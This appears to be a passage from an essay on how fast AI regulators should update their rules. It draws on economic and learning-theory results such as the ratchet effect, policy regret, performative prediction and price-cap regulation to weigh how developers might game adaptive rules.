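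An example shows how the same thing could happen with AI safety. Suppose a licence to sell an AI model is worth 10 a year to a developer and requires a safety level of 5. Each unit of safety costs an efficient developer 1 and an inefficient one 2. The regulator cannot tell them apart, so it offers a one-off bonus to any developer that reaches level 8 this year. Next year it will demand level 10 from those that did and level 5 from everyone else. Developers may give up their licences at any time, and they value a unit of next year's profit at 0.9 now.

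An efficient developer that stays at level 5 earns 10 − 5 = 5 each year, or 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 in all. If it reaches level 8 for a bonus of B, it earns 10 − 8 + B = 2 + B this year and 10 − 10 = 0 next year. It therefore needs a bonus of at least 7.5 to do as well at level 8 as at level 5.

An inefficient developer earns nothing at level 5, because complying costs 10, which is all the licence is worth. Reaching level 8 costs 16, so the developer profits this year only if the bonus B is above 6. It then gives up the licence next year, because level 10 would cost 20.

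| Bonus | Efficient developer | Inefficient developer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Stays at level 5 | Stays at level 5 |
| Between 6 and 7.5 | Stays at level 5 | Reaches level 8, then leaves |
| Above 7.5 | Reaches level 8 | Reaches level 8, then leaves |

No bonus attracts the efficient developer alone. If the bonus is between 6 and 7.5, only the inefficient developer accepts, so a regulator that took level 8 as a sign of efficiency would mistake the inefficient developer for the efficient one. In *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) describe a similar "take-the-money-and-run" temptation for high-cost sellers to trade a lot at high prices early on and then break the contract.

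Suppose the regulator can promise to keep the requirement at 5 next year for everyone. The efficient developer no longer loses next year's profit by doing well, so a bonus of 3 is enough to cover the cost of its three extra units of safety. The inefficient developer still loses money on any bonus below 6, so only the efficient one will accept a bonus from 3 to just under 6. But once the regulator knows which developer is efficient, it has a reason to break its promise, because it could demand level 10 from that developer without driving it out. Supporters of slower, announced updates have proposed ways for a regulator to bind itself.

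The result depends on how much developers care about the future. Without a promise, the efficient developer needs a bonus of 3 + 5w, where w is the weight it gives to next year. This is below 6 only if w is below 0.6, so a regulator can learn more easily from a start-up that may not survive the year than from an established company. Rule lag also helps the regulator in this example. If the stricter requirement took effect more than four months into next year, a bonus just under 6 would again attract only the efficient developer, because that developer would keep enough of next year's profit.

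### When firms differ by degrees

The regulator's task is harder when there are many possible levels of efficiency. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees the cost but does not know how efficient the firm is or how hard it worked. Laffont and Tirole prove that if efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period payment scheme gets every type of firm to reveal its efficiency through its costs.

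The proof compares what a firm loses now by pretending to be slightly less efficient than it is with what it gains next period. The firm stays close to its best choice today, so its loss grows roughly with the square of the pretence, while its gain grows in direct proportion. If the loss is half the square and next period is weighted 0.9, a firm that understates its efficiency by 0.1 loses 0.005 now and gains 0.09. Every firm that expects the regulator to believe it therefore wants to understate its efficiency slightly.

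At best the regulator can sort firms into broad bands. If the burden of effort rises with its square, the cost levels that firms in different bands choose must be at least w/a apart, where w is the weight on the next period and a measures how steeply that burden rises. The more firms care about the future, the less finely the regulator can tell them apart. If the regulator could commit in advance, it would do best in this model to offer the same scheme in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first.

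Laffont and Tirole give two reasons why a regulator often cannot commit to not tightening its rules later. One government cannot bind the next, and nobody can write a contract for tasks or technologies that are hard to describe in advance. The second reason fits frontier AI especially well, since a regulator that promised in 2022 not to tighten its rules for chatbots would not have known what capabilities that promise would cover.

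Two features of the AI industry may weaken the ratchet. Laffont and Tirole assume that a firm's efficiency stays roughly the same between periods. If a developer's skill at making models safe changed completely each year, this year's result would tell the regulator nothing about next year, and the developer would have no reason to hide its skill. Developers also compete for customers and investors. Laffont and Tirole contrast their model with one by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which employers compete for workers and the workers try to look capable. An AI developer has reason to hide its ability from the regulator but show it to customers and investors, so it is most likely to hide things that customers would not notice, such as how cheaply it could add a safeguard.

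A regulator with little evidence of its own must either leave an adaptive speed limit unchanged or adjust it using developers' results, which brings back the ratchet effect.

### Spending money to keep prices up

A firm can mislead a regulator without reporting anything false. In 1979 the economists Ingo Vogelsang and Jörg Finsinger proposed a way to regulate a monopoly that knows its own costs and customers better than the regulator does. Each year the regulator allows any prices at which the quantities sold last year would have brought in no more than last year's costs. A firm that cuts its costs keeps the extra profit for a year, and then the lower costs reduce the prices it may charge. If the firm cares only about the current year's profit, repeated adjustment leads to efficient prices.

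In *Strategic Firm Behavior under a Dynamic Regulatory Adjustment Process*, Sappington (1980) found that a firm that looks further ahead might waste money on purpose, use an inefficient mix of inputs, or spend too much on research or on increasing demand. Waste raises this year's costs, which raises next year's allowed price.

Suppose a product costs 4 a unit to make and sells for 10 this year, and that customers buy 200 − 10p units at price p. The firm sells 100 units this year. If it keeps its costs at 4, next year's price will be 4 and it will earn nothing. If it instead wastes 1 on each unit, its profit falls by 100 this year, but it may charge 5 next year. It then sells 150 units, cuts out the waste and earns 150, which is worth 135 today at a weight of 0.9. The waste is profitable because the firm bears it on 100 units but collects the higher price on 150. Customers pay more, and the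 100 spent on waste benefits no one. Sappington concludes that, under reasonable conditions, such behaviour significantly reduces the combined gains of consumers and producers.

An auditor would find nothing wrong in this firm's accounts, since it did spend the money. Similarly, if the regulator based next year's testing duties on what this year's tests had cost, an AI developer could run slow, expensive tests and report their cost accurately.

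Sappington also found that the type and extent of a firm's strategic behaviour depend on what it knows about the regulatory regime. If regulators published the conditions for revising rules, as Schrepel proposes, firms would therefore also learn which of their actions will affect the next rule.

### Releases and unfinished safeguards

A developer may also influence the rules by changing what the regulator has to guard against. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study how releasing a new AI model can lead a regulator to change a market's rules even if nobody uses the model. They call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

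Their data come from an existing benchmark that records 587,000 decisions by 13 language models in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. In their analysis, two traders each choose a model to act for them. A regulator chooses the rules, such as what information the traders share and how many rounds they have, to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible. The researchers then give the traders another model to choose from and work out what the traders and the regulator would do.

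In one bargaining example, two traders, Alice and Bob, start with payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50, and the fairness score is 1.00. Alice then releases a new model. Under the old rules she would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that give a fairness score of 0.990. Neither trader uses the new model under these rules, but Alice's payoff rises to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46.

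Across more than 50,000 comparisons, up to about three in ten of the releases that helped one side and hurt the other worked this way. The effect became more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, its share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. A release can alter the policy in more ways when the regulator has this power, because the best policy after the release may be to ban some other model as well as change the rules. The effect became rarer again when the regulator could ban many models.

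The regulator in this study has full information and reacts at once, so the effect does not come from a delay in getting information or in reacting. Keeping the old rules would not have helped in the example either, since it would have left fairness at 0.976. But the study covers two-player games about dividing money. It does not model a developer's decision to release something for this purpose, and Shapira and colleagues say it does not show that the effect has occurred in a real market.

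Work on older industries describes related tactics. Environmental regulators often want to force firms to develop cleaner technology but cannot commit to a standard in advance. Puller (2006) explains in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* that firms then choose how much to innovate with the future standard in mind. Kleit (1988) examined rules that require heavy investment before they take effect. If a firm has not made the investment by the deadline, enforcing the rule can be very costly to society. A developer that has not finished its safeguards on time could likewise force an AI regulator to choose between shutting down a widely used service and postponing the rule.

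### How a weak rule can lower safety

A regulator unsure of the danger may begin with a mild rule and plan to tighten it later. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* uses a two-firm model with simple numbers to show why a mild start can backfire.

A general-purpose developer first raises a model's safety to x, at a cost of x². A specialist then raises it to y for a particular use, at a further cost of (y − x)². The product sells for y, and the two firms share the revenue equally. With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer also adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

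Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to supply all the safety, which costs 0.16. Its share of the revenue is 0.2, so it still makes a small profit and complies. The developer also receives 0.2, with no costs, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop investing and makes the product less safe.

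The model also contains a remedy. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, the product's safety doubles to 1 and each firm earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, more than it would without regulation. The firms could not reach this outcome by informal agreement, because the specialist would save money by cutting back once the developer had invested. A binding rule prevents this, so both firms have reason to welcome it.

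The harm therefore comes from setting a low minimum for the specialist alone, and a regulator can avoid it by also regulating the developer. An adaptive regulator that starts with a low minimum and raises it slowly may spend its first years in the range where the rule reduces safety. It might then mistake the fall in safety for proof that the technology had become more dangerous.

### A simulation of firms that learn

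The models so far assume that firms work out their best response perfectly. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that find it by trial and error. Each of 80 firms chooses among seven strategies, which range from doing more than the rule requires to breaking it openly. Firms repeat what has been profitable and copy successful rivals. The paper compares five types of regulation and runs each 30 times with different random seeds, for 240 periods per run.

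Two of the five regimes have fixed rules, which are vague in one and machine-readable (precise enough for software to check) in the other. The other three start from machine-readable rules and revise them. An ordinary adaptive regulator moves the legal limit and the audit rate when it sees more harm or more firms close to the limit. A learning regulator uses trial and error, as the firms do. The last regulator adds random variation in audits and an outcome check, which triggers action when harm appears even if the firm has met the rule.

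| Regime | Harm to consumers | Share of firms just inside the limit | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.175 | 0.367 | 0 |
| Machine-readable, fixed | 0.202 | 0.411 | 0 |
| Ordinary updating | 0.194 | 0.409 | 0.244 |
| Learning regulator | 0.183 | 0.382 | 3.111 |
| Random audits and outcome check | 0.177 | 0.380 | 0.200 |

Ordinary updating reduced harm by about 4% compared with fixed machine-readable rules, but it had no reliable effect on how many firms stayed just inside the limit. Many firms moved to just inside the new limit. The learning regulator did better on both measures, but it produced about 13 times as much rule churn as ordinary updating. The author suggests that the learning regulator may have had too little training and that its goals gave too little weight to stability.

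The design with random audits and an outcome check reduced harm by about 12% without increasing the average number of audits. Nearly all of the benefit came from the outcome check. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with both features, 0.179 without the random variation and 0.197 without the outcome check. Increasing only the number of audits left harm at 0.196. This regulator could limit gaming only because it observed some of the harm directly, though the signal was noisy and partly delayed. An AI regulator worried about rare catastrophes may have no such signal until it is too late to prevent one.

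The simulation is the work of a single author, who chose its parameters to make the mechanism visible and did not estimate them from any industry. Harm is low under vague rules partly because he built the model so that precise rules, besides clarifying the limit, make firms adjust faster, copy one another more and do more harm through loopholes. The model leaves out courts, lobbying and political delay, and its 80 firms are more numerous and anonymous than the few companies at the AI frontier. The results show that faster updating can fail to stop gaming under plausible assumptions, but a regulator cannot use them to estimate how large the effect would be.

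### Why a learner cannot guarantee low regret

Computer scientists have a more general result about learning against an opponent who reacts. In online learning, a decision-maker chooses repeatedly and sees the outcome each time. Regret is how much worse it did than if it had made the best single choice throughout. A good algorithm keeps regret sublinear, meaning total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero.

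Suppose a regulator sets rule r₁ in the first month, r₂ in the second and so on, and that harm in month t is hₜ(r₁, …, rₜ), because developers remember earlier rules. After T months, ordinary regret, also called external regret, is

Σ hₜ(r₁, …, rₜ) − min over r of Σ hₜ(r₁, …, rₜ₋₁, r)

The second sum replaces only the current month's rule and leaves the history as it was. It therefore ignores how developers would have behaved if the regulator had followed a different rule from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this measure becomes inadequate when the opponent adapts. They define policy regret, which changes the whole history:

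Σ hₜ(r₁, …, rₜ) − min over r of Σ hₜ(r, r, …, r)

"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proves that no algorithm that sees only the results of its own choices can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory.

Suppose some developers respond to a strict first rule by moving their riskiest work abroad for good, while others respond to a lenient first rule by starting a risky project that they never give up. Either response causes 1 unit of harm in every later month, whatever the regulator does next, and the regulator does not know which kind of developer it faces. If it starts with the wrong rule, then after 60 months there will have been 59 more units of harm than if it had started with the other rule. This difference is the policy regret, and it keeps growing. Ordinary regret is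 0 because both rules would have produced the same harm from the second month on, so the regulator could study its records for years without finding any sign of a mistake.

The guarantee becomes possible if the opponent's memory is short. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes a method in which the learner keeps each choice for a block of rounds longer than the opponent remembers, so that most of the block shows how the opponent behaves under that choice alone. A regulator using this method would leave each rule in place until developers had stopped reacting to the previous one. Learning this way is slower than with a method built for an opponent that does not react, and it cannot help with a permanent reaction.

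The theorem covers every conceivable opponent, including one that would harm itself to defeat the learner. Developers want profits, which rules out many of these opponents' reactions, so a regulator could do better in practice than the theorem guarantees. The 59 months of harm in the example came from an irreversible choice, so the result is most troubling for decisions such as where to build a laboratory or whether to publish a model's weights.

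### Whether commitment can deter adaptation

One reply is that a regulator can make adaptation unprofitable. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies banks that share warnings about money laundering. The launderers watch which accounts the regulator freezes, then split their transfers or change their routes. Ni and colleagues accept that low policy regret is generally unachievable against such opponents, so they use ordinary regret and assume that launderers see each action only after a delay.

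In this mechanism, the regulator promises credit to banks whose warnings prove accurate. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much credit an early warning earns, with values near 1 giving it almost full credit. Launderers' adaptation adds an amount to regret that grows with time but is proportional to (1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces this factor from 0.25 to 0.01. If the cost of adapting also rises more and more steeply the further launderers depart from their preferred methods, there is a value of γ above which they do best not to adapt, because they expect the regulator to catch them early whatever they change.

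The argument applies only partly to AI. In the model, criminals are the adversaries and regulated firms are the regulator's informants, but a frontier developer may be both adversary and informant. Developers usually see a rule in draft, so the assumed delay may not hold. Even if it does, an opponent who learns late may remember for years. Ordinary regret can also fail to capture permanent harm, as the example of the two first rules showed. The general idea still applies when adapting is expensive, such as when a developer would have to retrain a large model to escape a rule.

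The same model suggests that compulsory reporting does little on its own. Banks bear the cost of investigations while everyone shares the benefit, so they have a reason to understate risk. In a simulation, mandatory sharing without credits achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, compared with 54% with no sharing. With credits, the figure was 87%. The credits use a scoring rule that gives a bank its highest expected score when it reports its honest estimate. A bank that believes a transfer has a 70% chance of being illegal expects a score of 0.79 if it reports 70%, but 0.77 if it reports 56%.

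The regulator can calculate those scores only after it learns which transfers were illegal. Ni and colleagues assume that it learns this from audits, subpoenas or other sources that do not depend on the bank's own report. An AI regulator could score developers' forecasts of common incidents this way, but not their forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

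The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, opposes regulating frontier development for a different reason. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that governments cannot control the development of more capable systems, because developers can move beyond their reach and others will continue elsewhere. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis.

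Koonin first argues that AI development is harder to verify than work on nuclear or biological weapons. Inspectors can find a nuclear weapons programme because it needs enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA can at least screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI development leaves no comparable trace, because the chips are on sale, much of the knowledge is public, a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

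Koonin adds that states have little reason to comply. He compares an AI treaty with agreements on greenhouse gases, which countries signed and then missed or abandoned once the costs became clear. AI also brings military power, so a country that obeyed a limit while its rivals did not would fall behind militarily as well as lose money. Open societies would comply visibly, while closed ones might not comply at all. Restraint would also mean giving up better medicine, farming and education, and he doubts any government could persuade voters to accept that for long.

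These points lead him to doubt even flexible supervision like that of bank examiners, who stay in constant contact with the firms they oversee. Banks submit to examiners because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory that found its supervisor intolerable could relocate, distribute its work or release its models openly. If so, even a regulator that updated its rules perfectly would control only the developers who chose to stay.

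Koonin's case is stronger against a worldwide limit than against national rules for the largest developers. He notes that a few private companies dominate frontier development, and a government can easily find them. Moving abroad would also be costly for a company that relied on domestic staff, data centres and customers. It is harder to say how far behind other developers are. If they could reproduce a leading model a year later from published methods, a national cap on the leaders would delay that model's dangers by about a year.

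He still wants American laboratories to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He sees merit in examiners who can require changes before a problem becomes a public crisis, though he warns that these requirements may become "compliance theater". The ratchet effect suggests one way this could happen. If candid records lead examiners to demand more, laboratories will have a reason to write less candid ones.

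## The case for slower, announced updates

Advocates of slower updates agree with the sceptics that firms distort their conduct and reports to influence the next rule, and add that firms stand to gain more from doing so the sooner the regulator acts. They conclude that a regulator should revise its rules seldom, on dates announced in advance, using evidence gathered up to a stated cut-off. This approach deliberately accepts some rule lag so that firms have time to settle under each rule and the regulator's data show how they behave once they have adjusted. The arguments come from machine learning research on models that alter their own training data, and from an older debate among economists about whether governments should bind themselves.

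### When repeated revision settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. If a bank judges that a borrower is risky, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the data include defaults that its own rates helped cause. A regulator is in a similar position when it revises a rule using data from the firms bound by it.

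Write θ for the setting of a rule, D(θ) for the data that appear once firms have responded to it, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss from applying θ to a case z. Repeated revision means choosing

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data drawn from D(θₜ)

A rule is stable if this procedure returns the same rule again. Whether the procedure ever reaches a stable rule depends on three numbers. The first, ε, measures how far the data shift for each unit of change in the rule. The second, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best rule for given data, and the third, β, how fast the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each revision multiplies the gap between the current rule and the stable one by at most εβ/γ. Revision therefore converges whenever

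ε < γ/β

The gap shrinks only if firms don't react too strongly to each revision. A gap of 16 falls to 8, 4 and 2 if each response is half the size of the last gap, but grows to 20, 25 and about 31 if each response is 1.25 times the last gap.

If any of these conditions fails, the guarantee no longer holds, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) finds that revision can still converge with a less well-behaved loss, under a slightly different assumption about how the data respond. But for some responses, there is no stable rule to converge to. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the regulator picks a strictness between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the level of danger. Firms behave if strictness is at least 0.5, which makes the danger 0; otherwise the danger is 1. A regulator that starts at 1 sees no danger and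 relaxes the rule to 0. The danger then returns, so the regulator goes back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Its squared error is 1 in every period, whereas keeping strictness at 0.5 regardless of the data would give an error of only 0.25.

Smaller steps can help when firms' responses make the regulator overshoot. Suppose a rule is too strict by 16 units, and the resulting data look so safe that the regulator would next choose a rule too lenient by 20. If it moves only halfway towards that rule, it ends up too lenient by 2, and after another half step it is too strict by 0.25. But if firms' responses push every revision further in the same direction, the gap still grows with half steps, only more slowly, from 16 to 18 to about 20.

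A stable rule may also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable rule is the one with the greatest loss. Repeated revision converges on that rule if each response is between half and all of the last gap. This can happen because the regulator bases each revision on firms' present behaviour and never considers how they would behave under a very different rule. However, Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable rule must be close to the best one when firms respond weakly and the loss is well behaved.

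These results support waiting between revisions in one respect, because they assume that the data behind each revision come from firms that have finished responding to the current rule. If a regulator revises sooner, its data mix old and new behaviour, and the proof no longer applies. But the guarantee depends on the number of revisions, so longer gaps between them slow progress. Getting from 16 to 2 takes three revisions, which is nine months for a regulator that revises each quarter and nine years for one that revises every three years.

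### Who leads and who follows

Speed also changes what firms respond to. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study a decision-maker, such as a bank or an email provider, that scores people who can alter their own data. In game theory, the leader's choice is fixed first and the follower responds to it. Zrnic and colleagues argue that which side leads depends on how often each side updates, whereas earlier work assumed that the decision-maker always leads.

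If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it, so the provider leads and they follow. If the provider instead retrains the filter every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, the filter that was running when they wrote an email hardly matters. They do better to anticipate how retraining will change the filter in response to their emails, which makes them the leaders. Some ride-hailing drivers have used this strategy on a pricing algorithm by logging off together, waiting for the apparent shortage to push fares up, and then logging back on.

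This is an argument for regulators to update rules slowly. Developers have reason to respond to a rule that will last for years, but if the rule changes monthly, they have reason to try to influence the next version, as in the ratchet effect. However, Zrnic and colleagues also examine whether each side does better by moving first or second, and their findings weigh against a general preference for slowness.

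One of their models shows why. A decision-maker predicts an outcome from a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct weight is 1. The people being scored want high predictions and can raise the feature by up to 2. If they raise it by m, the decision-maker's best weight is 1/(1 + m²), because manipulation makes the feature less reliable.

| Who leads | Shift in the feature | Weight on the feature | Gain to the people scored | Decision-maker's loss |
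|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People scored | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the decision-maker leads, the weight is already set, so people shift the feature as far as they can. When people lead, they stop at 1 because they know that a bigger shift will reduce the weight, and both sides do better than when the decision-maker leads. If people can't shift the feature by more than 1, it makes no difference who leads.

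Zrnic and colleagues then simulated both orders with a classifier that sorts cases into two groups. They drew 100 artificial cases and ran 50,000 rounds, with the faster side making 200 updates in each round. When people could move their data by up to 2 units and the favourable group made up 10% or 50% of the population, both sides did clearly better if the people led. At 90%, or with a limit of 1 unit, the two orders produced the same long-run result. A second set of runs replaced the limit with a penalty for moving away from one's true data. Both sides again did better when the people led. The gap shrank as the penalty rose, and it vanished when the penalty was high and the favourable group made up 90% of the population.

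A fast decision-maker gained most where manipulation was easy, which is also where sceptics expect the most trouble from developers. But the models are simple. In the linear one, the decision-maker cannot subtract a shift that everybody makes, as a regulator might if it knew the size. The linear model also assumes that the people choose one shift jointly. A few large developers might fit that assumption better than thousands of spammers would, since each developer can see that its own conduct affects the next rule.

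According to Zrnic and colleagues, either side may prefer to lead or to follow, but following is never worse when one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, a regulator that announces which of two safety tests it will run lets a developer prepare for that test alone. Their theory assumes that only the decision-maker can choose how quickly it updates. If firms can choose too and both sides want to lead, each may slow down to make the other follow, and in the extreme they never interact. A regulator bound by formal procedure may have to lead, because developers can change a model faster than it can change a rule.

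### How delay affects a patient developer

A patient firm can still gain by misleading a slow regulator. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) calculate how much delay removes that incentive. In their model, a learner repeatedly announces an action, and an agent who knows the learner's method responds. The agent may accept a worse result now to mislead the learner. To prevent this, Haghtalab and colleagues make the learner wait D rounds before using anything it observes.

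Suppose the agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each round and values a payoff one round later at a fraction γ of its present worth. Whatever it does today can affect only payoffs at least D rounds away, and all of those together are worth at most

γᴰ/(1 − γ)

The agent will therefore never give up more than this today. To push the figure down to a chosen level e, Haghtalab and colleagues set

D = T × ln(T/e), rounded up, where T = 1/(1 − γ)

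If a round is a year and e is half of the most a firm can earn in a year, the delay needed depends on how much the firm values future earnings. A start-up might value next year's earnings at 0.5 times this year's, perhaps because it may not survive. Its T is then 2, and a delay of three years is enough. An established company that values next year's earnings at 0.9 times this year's has a T of 10, so the delay must be 30 years, which is longer than any AI regulator could wait.

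The formula is demanding because it allows for one year's conduct determining all later profits. In practice, a misleading result may affect only one revision. In the earlier licence example, a bonus could single out the efficient developer only if that developer gave the year of stricter rules a weight below 0.6. With a yearly weight of 0.9, the regulator would have to wait five years before imposing the stricter requirement, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. A five-year wait is within the range of real rules, but a regulator would learn little about present models from a test result that old.

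Haghtalab and colleagues also compare delay with batching, in which the learner holds its rule for a fixed period and then revises it using everything it has seen. A published review schedule is a form of batching. Batching alone leaves firms with a strong incentive to mislead just before each review, because what they do on the last day of a period can influence the rule that begins the next day. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this problem by running two copies of the method in alternate periods, which at most doubles the learner's total loss compared with the best fixed action. A regulator could similarly base the rule for 2031 to 2033 on evidence from before 2028, leaving out what firms did as the review approached.

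Revising rules less often therefore has a different effect from using older evidence. Less frequent revisions give firms fewer chances to mislead the regulator, but make each chance more valuable because the resulting rule lasts longer. In the earlier example based on Sappington's work, wasting 100 brought a firm 150 the next year. If the higher price lasted for five years, the same waste would bring 750 before discounting. An advocate of slow revision therefore has to ask for an early cut-off date for evidence as well as a long interval between revisions.

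### Rules against discretion

Economists have argued since the 1970s about how far governments should bind themselves to rules. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) claims that a government which makes the best choice at every moment may do worse over time than one which keeps to a rule. The argument holds even if officials are competent and honest. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) observes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where no interests conflict.

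Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds. If the government could convince people that it would never pay for dams, they would stay away. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the sensible choice. So people build, and the government pays. Each decision is right when the government makes it, but the result is worse than if a law had banned building at the start. Decisions like this can also discourage useful activity, as with patents. After someone has invented a medicine, the public would gain most from letting every company make it, but if the government did this each time, people would soon invent less.

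A regulator that excuses developers from a safety deadline because their product is already widely used has the same problem as the government on the flood plain. Developers who expect to be excused have less reason to finish the work. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this problem in theory because their regulator never wants to depart from the limit.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that learns. It adjusts a tax credit for business investment according to its estimate of how firms invest. Firms respond by changing their investment, and the government re-estimates and adjusts the credit again. Perdomo and colleagues analysed much the same loop four decades later, and the simulated version went wrong in similar ways. The policy usually settled down, but always on one that some simple fixed formula could beat, typically by a wide margin. In one run the economy improved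 for the first two revisions and deteriorated after the third. The final policy was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone, by roughly the equivalent of every target variable being 10% off. In another run the economy swung more widely with each revision and never settled.

Their remedy was simple rules whose breach everyone would notice and which would be slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. A legislature that must wait two years has little reason to exploit decisions people have already made, because people will have time to make new ones.

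A rule in this sense can still respond to evidence. Kydland and Prescott's framework allows policies that depend on what the government later observes, as long as the government states in advance how it will respond. A law that lowers a computing threshold by a set amount whenever a published measure of algorithmic efficiency doubles would be both adaptive and a rule. Officials exercise discretion when they decide afresh how to respond to each new finding.

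*Environmental regulation with technology adoption, learning and strategic behavior* (Tarui and Polasky, 2005) models a firm that must invest in cleaner technology before the regulator learns how much damage a pollutant does. Under discretion, the regulator updates its policy after learning, so the firm distorts its investment to influence the update. Under rules, the regulator never updates its policy, so the firm has no reason to distort its investment, but the policy may be badly wrong if the findings are surprising. Neither approach is efficient except in special cases. Rules do better when uncertainty about the damage is small, and discretion does better when it is large.

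Updating a standard is better than leaving it fixed only if the error it corrects does more harm than the firm's distortion. Suppose the ideal standard will turn out to be d units above or below today's best guess, with equal probability, and society's loss is the square of any error. A fixed standard produces a loss of d². An updated one has no error, but the firm's distortion produces a loss of 4. If d is 1, the fixed standard's loss is only 1, so the regulator should leave the rule alone. If d is 3, the fixed standard's loss is 9, so updating is better.

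Frontier AI looks more like the second case, since informed people disagree widely about how dangerous the next models will be. But Tarui and Polasky's fixed rule never changes. An announced schedule lies between their two extremes, because it eventually uses what the regulator has learned. Their model suggests that the more a regulator expects to learn, the more often it should schedule updates.

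### Lag as an incentive in utility regulation

Utility regulators have deliberately delayed price adjustments for decades. A gas or telephone network with no competitors has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator immediately cuts its prices to match. Under a price cap, the regulator sets limits on prices several years ahead, and the company keeps whatever it saves until the next review. When Britain privatised British Telecom in 1984, the government limited the average increase in its main prices to three percentage points below inflation for five years.

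Suppose a company sells 100 units a year and could save 1 on each by reorganising, at a one-off cost of 250. With a review every year, it would keep the saving for only one year and lose 150 overall, so it does not reorganise. With a review every five years, it saves 500 if it reorganises at the start, a net gain of 250, and customers get the lower price from the sixth year.

A fixed period can also encourage a company to delay savings. In the same example, if the company thinks of the reorganisation at the start of the fourth year, only two years of savings, worth 200, remain before the review, so it does better to wait until the next period begins. The incentive to find savings also depends on the regulator keeping its word when profits look embarrassingly high. In 1995, Britain's electricity regulator reopened price limits for local distribution companies within a year of proposing them,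 after a takeover battle had shown how much money one company could afford to give its shareholders. A longer period is not always better, either. Britain's energy regulator adopted eight-year price controls for gas and electricity networks in 2013, then returned to five years in the next round.

An AI regulator could borrow the idea for requirements where firms differ in skill and it wants to learn from the best of them. If a developer finds a cheap way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, a promise not to raise the requirement for three years lets it enjoy the advantage and gives it less reason to hide the method. But waiting can be riskier with safety rules than with price caps. If a price cap is too generous, customers overpay for a few years until the regulator can lower prices at the next review, whereas a safety rule that is too lenient for three years may allow harm that no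 later review can repair.

### When the technology changes between revisions

Nearly all of these results assume that the two sides interact many times under much the same conditions. Haghtalab and colleagues' guarantees concern losses over a long series of rounds, and Zrnic and colleagues ran their simulations for 50,000 rounds. A regulator that reviews its rules every three years gets three rounds in a decade. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a rule produces the same data whenever it is applied. Frontier AI fails this condition, because a testing rule that was adequate for one generation of models may produce quite different results with the next.

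Revising a rule still helps when the technology keeps changing, but it limits how closely the rule can follow. Suppose each revision would halve the gap between the rule and the point where it would settle, while technical progress adds one unit to the gap every month. With yearly revisions, the gap eventually cycles between 12 units just after a revision and 24 just before the next. With quarterly revisions, it cycles between 3 and 6. More frequent revisions help until the regulator starts measuring firms that have not finished responding to the last one. If developers need six months to adapt their training and testing to a new rule, quarterly data would cover firms that are still adapting, and revisions based on that data might no longer halve the gap.

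Delay still reduces a developer's temptation to mislead when the industry is changing quickly. Haghtalab and colleagues allow the agent's payoffs to change from round to round, and their limit on what it will sacrifice depends only on its patience and the length of the delay. A cut-off date for evidence would therefore still discourage manipulation. But the regulator is no longer assured of a good rule, because they judge the learner against the best single action over the whole period, and in a changing industry even the best single rule may be poor.

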